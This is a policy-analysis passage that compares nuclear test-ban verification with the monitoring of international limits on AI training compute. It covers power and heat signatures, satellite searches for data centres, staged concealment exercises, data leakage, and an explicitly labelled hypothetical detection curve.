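| Archive of past cases | More than 2,000 nuclear tests | None for violations; records of past training runs could fill part of the gap |
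| Joint rehearsals | International trials from 1984 to 1996 | Could be built, through staged exercises |
| Data that others can recheck | Recordings open to all signatories, plus independent stations | Exists for satellite images, but hardly at all for data from inside a data centre |

### Power and heat as a signal

A cavity can weaken the seismic waves from an explosion but cannot remove them. Training an AI model also has an unavoidable physical effect, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. If each chip draws one kilowatt and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁵ operations uses:

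10²⁵/(4 × 10¹⁴) × 1,000 = 2.5 × 10¹³ joules

This is about six kilotons, roughly the energy of North Korea's 2013 test.

An AI developer can make the signal from a training run ten times weaker by taking ten times longer. A run that would take 29 days on 10,000 chips would take 290 days on 1,000, and the site would need one megawatt instead of ten. A bomb releases its energy in an instant, so a nuclear tester has to dig a cavity to get a similar reduction.

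Power and heat also indicate the size of a site but not what it does. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Thermal images could help show that a data centre is running, because it may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. But bitcoin mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts.

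Seismologists have to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, and they can often do so using the same recordings that detected the event. The best-tested signs of AI training, however, are rapid changes in a chip's electrical current, which a verifier can measure only with a sensor inside the building.

AI also has no obvious counterpart to radioactive xenon. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that uranium enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can find some distance away, but knows of nothing similar for AI. Monitors outside a data centre could find a large building that uses a lot of power, but could not prove what its chips had done.

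### Known data centres in place of earthquakes

Researchers could use known data centres to measure detection capability, much as seismologists use earthquakes. They could mix images of these sites with images of ordinary buildings and measure how many data centres of each size an analyst or a program finds. Joshua Clymer ran a small test roughly like this. If a program found 29 out of 29 sites of about the same size, researchers could be 95 percent confident that it detects at least 90 percent of such sites. There are enough sites for this, since Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide are above one megawatt.

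The list of known sites would have to come from a source other than the images. When NORSAR estimated a station's threshold using only earthquakes the station had detected, the estimate was 0.12 magnitude units too optimistic. A list compiled from satellite images would likewise leave out the data centres that satellites miss. Electricity companies' records would be a better source.

Calibration could be easier for sensors attached to chips than for seismometers, because permitted training is physically the same as prohibited training until it passes the limit, whereas an earthquake only resembles an explosion. Verifiers could record as much permitted training and inference as they liked, and use the recordings to measure both missed detections and false alarms. A data centre with 10,000 chips could produce 10,000 hours of recordings every hour.

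These calibrations would go out of date faster than seismic ones because operators regularly replace their chips, while the rock between a test site and a station changes very little in a few decades. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the same computing power to fit into smaller facilities as hardware improves. A satellite program that still found every site above ten megawatts would then miss sites with more computing power than before.

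### Records of past training runs

No international limit on AI training is in force, so there are no violations to study. But most of the nuclear tests that seismologists learned from were not violations either. The Soviet Union did not hide the existence of its test site at Semipalatinsk, and the site's archive still showed which explosions distant monitors had missed.

Past training runs could be used to test methods of monitoring AI. AI companies know when and where they trained their largest models, and on how many chips. If they shared this information with a trusted technical body, monitors could try to work out from satellite images and electricity records when each run began and ended, then compare their estimates with the actual dates. The 1999 plan to ask states for the exact places and times of past explosions is a seismic precedent.

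These records would provide little evidence about concealment, because the companies had no reason to hide their training from satellites. Seismologists also have little evidence about it, because only a few muffled nuclear explosions are on record.

For secret sites, the closest evidence comes from other treaties. Baker examined the four states where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. Tips from intelligence agencies were the main reason for the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran. In Iraq, the IAEA was using special powers granted after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA's routine procedures did not prompt any of the four investigations. This is a reason to take intelligence seriously as a verification layer, but we cannot infer from four discovered cases how many others went unnoticed.

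### Staging violations on purpose

The Group of Scientific Experts, whose history Console recounts, tested its monitoring methods for years before diplomats agreed on a treaty. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, takes this as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement. He also calls the Group an imperfect model, because it took two decades and could rely on existing arms-control institutions. For AI, he proposes short, repeated trials, which might begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. They would test what a monitoring system detects, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

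The CTBTO cannot yet carry out on-site inspections, but it rehearses them. Scoop reported one exercise near Budapest in 2024. Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper* summarises a study that describes regular, realistic exercises as essential to keeping the organisation ready.

Exercises for AI verification could be more realistic than seismic ones. An organiser could give one team several thousand chips and a few months to hide a training run, and ask another team to find it. The hidden run could train a harmless model and still use real chips, power and cooling. Seismologists cannot order a nuclear explosion in a cavity to check the decoupling factor, and chemical explosions are an uncertain substitute. By repeating the exercise with sites of different sizes, AI researchers could measure how much evasion reduces the chance of detection, for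 which no comparable measurements exist in nuclear testing.

Some exercises should contain no hidden run. Otherwise the searchers would know there was something to find, and the organisers could not measure false alarms. Even then, the results would probably overstate the chance of detecting a real violation, since a government could hide a site with resources that no test team has, such as its own power stations and control of the press.

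Baker and colleagues suggest that pilot programmes could start with voluntary commitments by companies, and that the US standards agency NIST could run a contest to defeat proposed verification systems. Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test, disclose who pays for the work, and have independent teams repeat it. The parties could then publish the conclusions and remaining uncertainty without explaining how to evade detection.

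### Data that reveal too much

A recording of ground motion contains few secrets, so the CTBTO can share it with every signatory. Outside seismologists can recheck a claim about a test with recordings from other stations, as they did after the alleged North Korean test of May 2010. Similarly, anyone who buys a satellite image of a data centre can use it to recheck a claim about the data centre.

Measurements from inside a data centre reveal much more sensitive information. Daley explains that to check that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might want to know how many chips there are, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. The same information could show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work. Even a series of totals might reveal how often a company runs experiments. Better analysis could later extract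 more from stored data than anyone expected when the operator handed them over.

Daley therefore wants "filterability", meaning the inspected party can verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent research that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that this would work for a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state.

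Researchers could publish recordings of trial runs on models that are not secret. Outsiders could then check how well a detector works in general, but they could not check an accusation against a particular data centre. The accused state might face charges based on a classified formula, as the Soviet Union did in the 1980s.

### From computation to capability

A limit on training computation is an indirect way to limit what AI models can do. Monitors have to estimate capability from computation, as seismologists estimate yield from magnitude. The seismic conversion differs between regions but stays the same over time, so once scientists had calibrated a test site, they could use the same conversion for later tests there.

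The relation between computation and capability keeps changing, because developers find algorithms that achieve the same result with fewer operations. A simple way to express this is:

effective computation = C × E

C is the number of operations, and E is the efficiency of current algorithms relative to those of a reference year. If E rises to 10, a run of 10²⁴ operations produces a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ in the reference year. The agreement's limit would then have to be ten times lower to give the same protection.

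The number of chips needed to break the limit in 29 days would then fall from 10,000 to 1,000, too few for satellites to find reliably. The layer would stop working even though the satellites were as good as before. The tenfold gain is hypothetical. The nuclear equivalent would be weapons designers needing smaller and smaller explosions to learn the same thing.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the limit at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect searches for hidden data centres to reach this point before monitoring of known sites or tracking of new chips do. Baker noted in 2023 that a limit should ideally change as algorithms improve.

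An adjustable limit would still miss some progress. Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities by doing more computation each time it answers a question, without a new training run. Baker and colleagues write that even perfect proof that a model stayed below a limit would not show that the limit addresses the risk.

More sensors cannot correct an outdated conversion, just as additional distant stations could not correct the American estimates of Soviet yields. To correct those, scientists needed explosions whose yields they knew independently. The closest equivalent for AI would be to test new models with known training computation at regular intervals and update E from the results, which would have to continue indefinitely, unlike the calibration of a test site.

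### A hypothetical capability curve

Suppose a treaty organisation wanted to publish an estimate for one verification layer, the search for undeclared data centres by satellite. It could use the same kind of curve that seismologists use for a station:

P(N) = Φ((log₁₀ N − μ)/σ)

Here N is the size of the site in H100-equivalents, μ is the logarithm of the size at which the chance of detection is 50 percent, and σ describes how gradually the chance rises with size.

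**The numbers that follow are invented to show the method. Nobody has measured this curve.** Its two starting points are loosely based on Koopmanschap and Barten. They judge that sites with 10,000 chips are mostly detectable if nobody hides them, and that a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, though monitors could not fully rule out a hidden one. The example treats both as a 90 percent chance of detection. With an assumed σ of 0.4, μ is about 3.49 for open sites and 4.49 for concealed ones.

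| Chips at the site | Approximate power | Chance of detection, open | Chance of detection, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 11 percent | Less than 0.1 percent |
| 3,000 | 3 MW | 49 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 90 percent | 11 percent |
| 30,000 | 30 MW | 99 percent | 49 percent |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | More than 99.9 percent | 90 percent |

The 90 percent detection threshold is therefore 10,000 chips for open sites and 100,000 for concealed ones. Clymer's program missed all four sites below ten megawatts in his sample. If the curve for open sites were right, the program would miss all four about 39 percent of the time, so his result is compatible with that curve. Many other curves would fit four sites equally well.

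A cheating state would want to stay well below the threshold. It could conceal about 9,400 chips with a 90 percent chance of escaping detection, and those chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month. On its own, this layer would be nearly useless for enforcing a limit of 10²⁵. It would be much more useful for a limit of 10²⁷, which the same chips would need more than eight years to reach. A state that concealed 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁷ in 290 days but would face a 90 percent chance of detection.

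The most important assumption is that concealment raises the threshold tenfold. This factor plays the same role as the decoupling factor for explosions. If it were 3, the state could safely hide about 2,800 chips and would need over three months to reach 10²⁵ operations. If it were 30, the state could hide 28,000 chips and finish in ten days. Tests on known data centres could improve the open curve, but measuring the concealment factor would require staged exercises.

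A useful estimate would also include a deadline. According to Baker, the IAEA's goals for declared nuclear sites specify an amount of material (8 kilograms for plutonium), a probability of detection and a time. The agency aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material, and it typically inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Critics think its amounts are two to eight times too large. For AI, the deadline should fall before the training run ends because, as Daley points out, finding a run after someone has copied the finished model gives no warning.

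Combining this curve with other layers would require care, because a site small enough to escape satellites is also less likely to have a whistleblower. Koopmanschap and Barten note that small sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Treating satellites and whistleblowers as independent would overstate their combined chance of detecting a site, just as treating seismic stations as independent does after a large earthquake.

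### What the nuclear record says about AI

In a 2023 study that he did mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, Baker expressed "qualified optimism" about AI verification. Nuclear verification had overcome several obstacles, above all secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent, and he argued that with the right preparation most would be no worse for AI. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, so governments might agree to reveal where their data centres are. American and Russian inspectors later counted warheads under soft covers that hid the design.

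His optimism depends on researchers developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. It also depends on governments setting up a limited verification system early, with enough flexibility and legal authority to expand it quickly when the political will arises.

Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty he studied. But these systems have faced few serious attempts to cheat. He says the IAEA's strengthened agreements are nearly untested against secret weapons work, and he calls the six North Korean detections only "some evidence" that the IMS works. His study therefore gives stronger support to the claim that states could accept AI verification than to any particular detection rate.

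The failures he describes may be more instructive. The IAEA's older agreements concentrated on declared nuclear facilities, and the agency missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Governments gave it stronger powers only after learning in 1991 how close Iraq had come to a bomb. Koopmanschap and Barten found a similar imbalance in eight proposals for AI agreements, which focused more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones.

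AI has an advantage here because, as Baker notes, the supply chain for advanced chips is much more concentrated than the one for uranium. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

### How much detection is enough

Daley describes the analogy between nuclear arms control and AI as "methodological, not strategic". AI researchers can borrow ways of thinking about detection and uncertainty, but they cannot assume governments have the same reasons to cooperate. Some nuclear agreements relied partly on each side accepting that the other was about as strong and could destroy it. If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring.

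Even with a well-measured detection curve, governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Daley gives the example of the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

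His main concern is that the problems of AI verification could make one another worse. A state that fears spying will share less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can use this doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI tools would help monitors detect violations but also extract secrets from the data.

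Daley does not measure how strong this cycle would be, and the dispute over Soviet yields suggests that it can be broken. That dispute delayed the 150-kiloton treaty for years, but both governments eventually accepted intrusive measurements at their test sites and ratified the treaty. The IMS avoids much of the problem because seismometers reveal little else. Satellite searches for data centres share this advantage, unlike sensors on chips.

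### Where other treaties are a poor guide

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a comparison of AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which found that none was a perfect model. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari for the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden, uses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties and identifies three specific problems. Other researchers' work suggests partial answers, though it does not reply directly to the analysis.

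The first problem is that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. Baker sees dual use as a similarity between AI and nuclear technology, because centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. But nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, while AI inspectors may have to judge whether a model is dangerous. A limit on computation avoids that judgement, but the amount of computation needed for a given capability keeps changing.

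Pay is another difficulty. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The gap would matter more for designing detectors and trying to defeat them than for routine inspections, if those resemble the nuclear inspections Baker describes, which rely heavily on counting, weighing and measuring.

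The rules for chemical weapons have largely held since 1997, but AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. The flexible legal powers and short trials that Baker and Daley propose would help. The seismic precedent is discouraging, though, because the Group of Scientific Experts held its first large trial eight years (4 to 16 AI cycles) after it began work.

Despite these problems, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global AI monitoring network modelled partly on the CTBTO's. It would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, and anomalies would automatically trigger inspections. They want automatic triggers because states seldom demand an inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally.

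Whether inspectors could keep up would depend on the false-alarm rate and on how small a site the agreement had to cover. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of at most about 1,325 data centres above ten megawatts, so an inspectorate about the size of the IAEA's might manage them. Above 0.1 megawatts there are 10,000 to 30,000. If each had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm every month, inspectors would have to investigate 1,200 to 3,600 false alarms a year.
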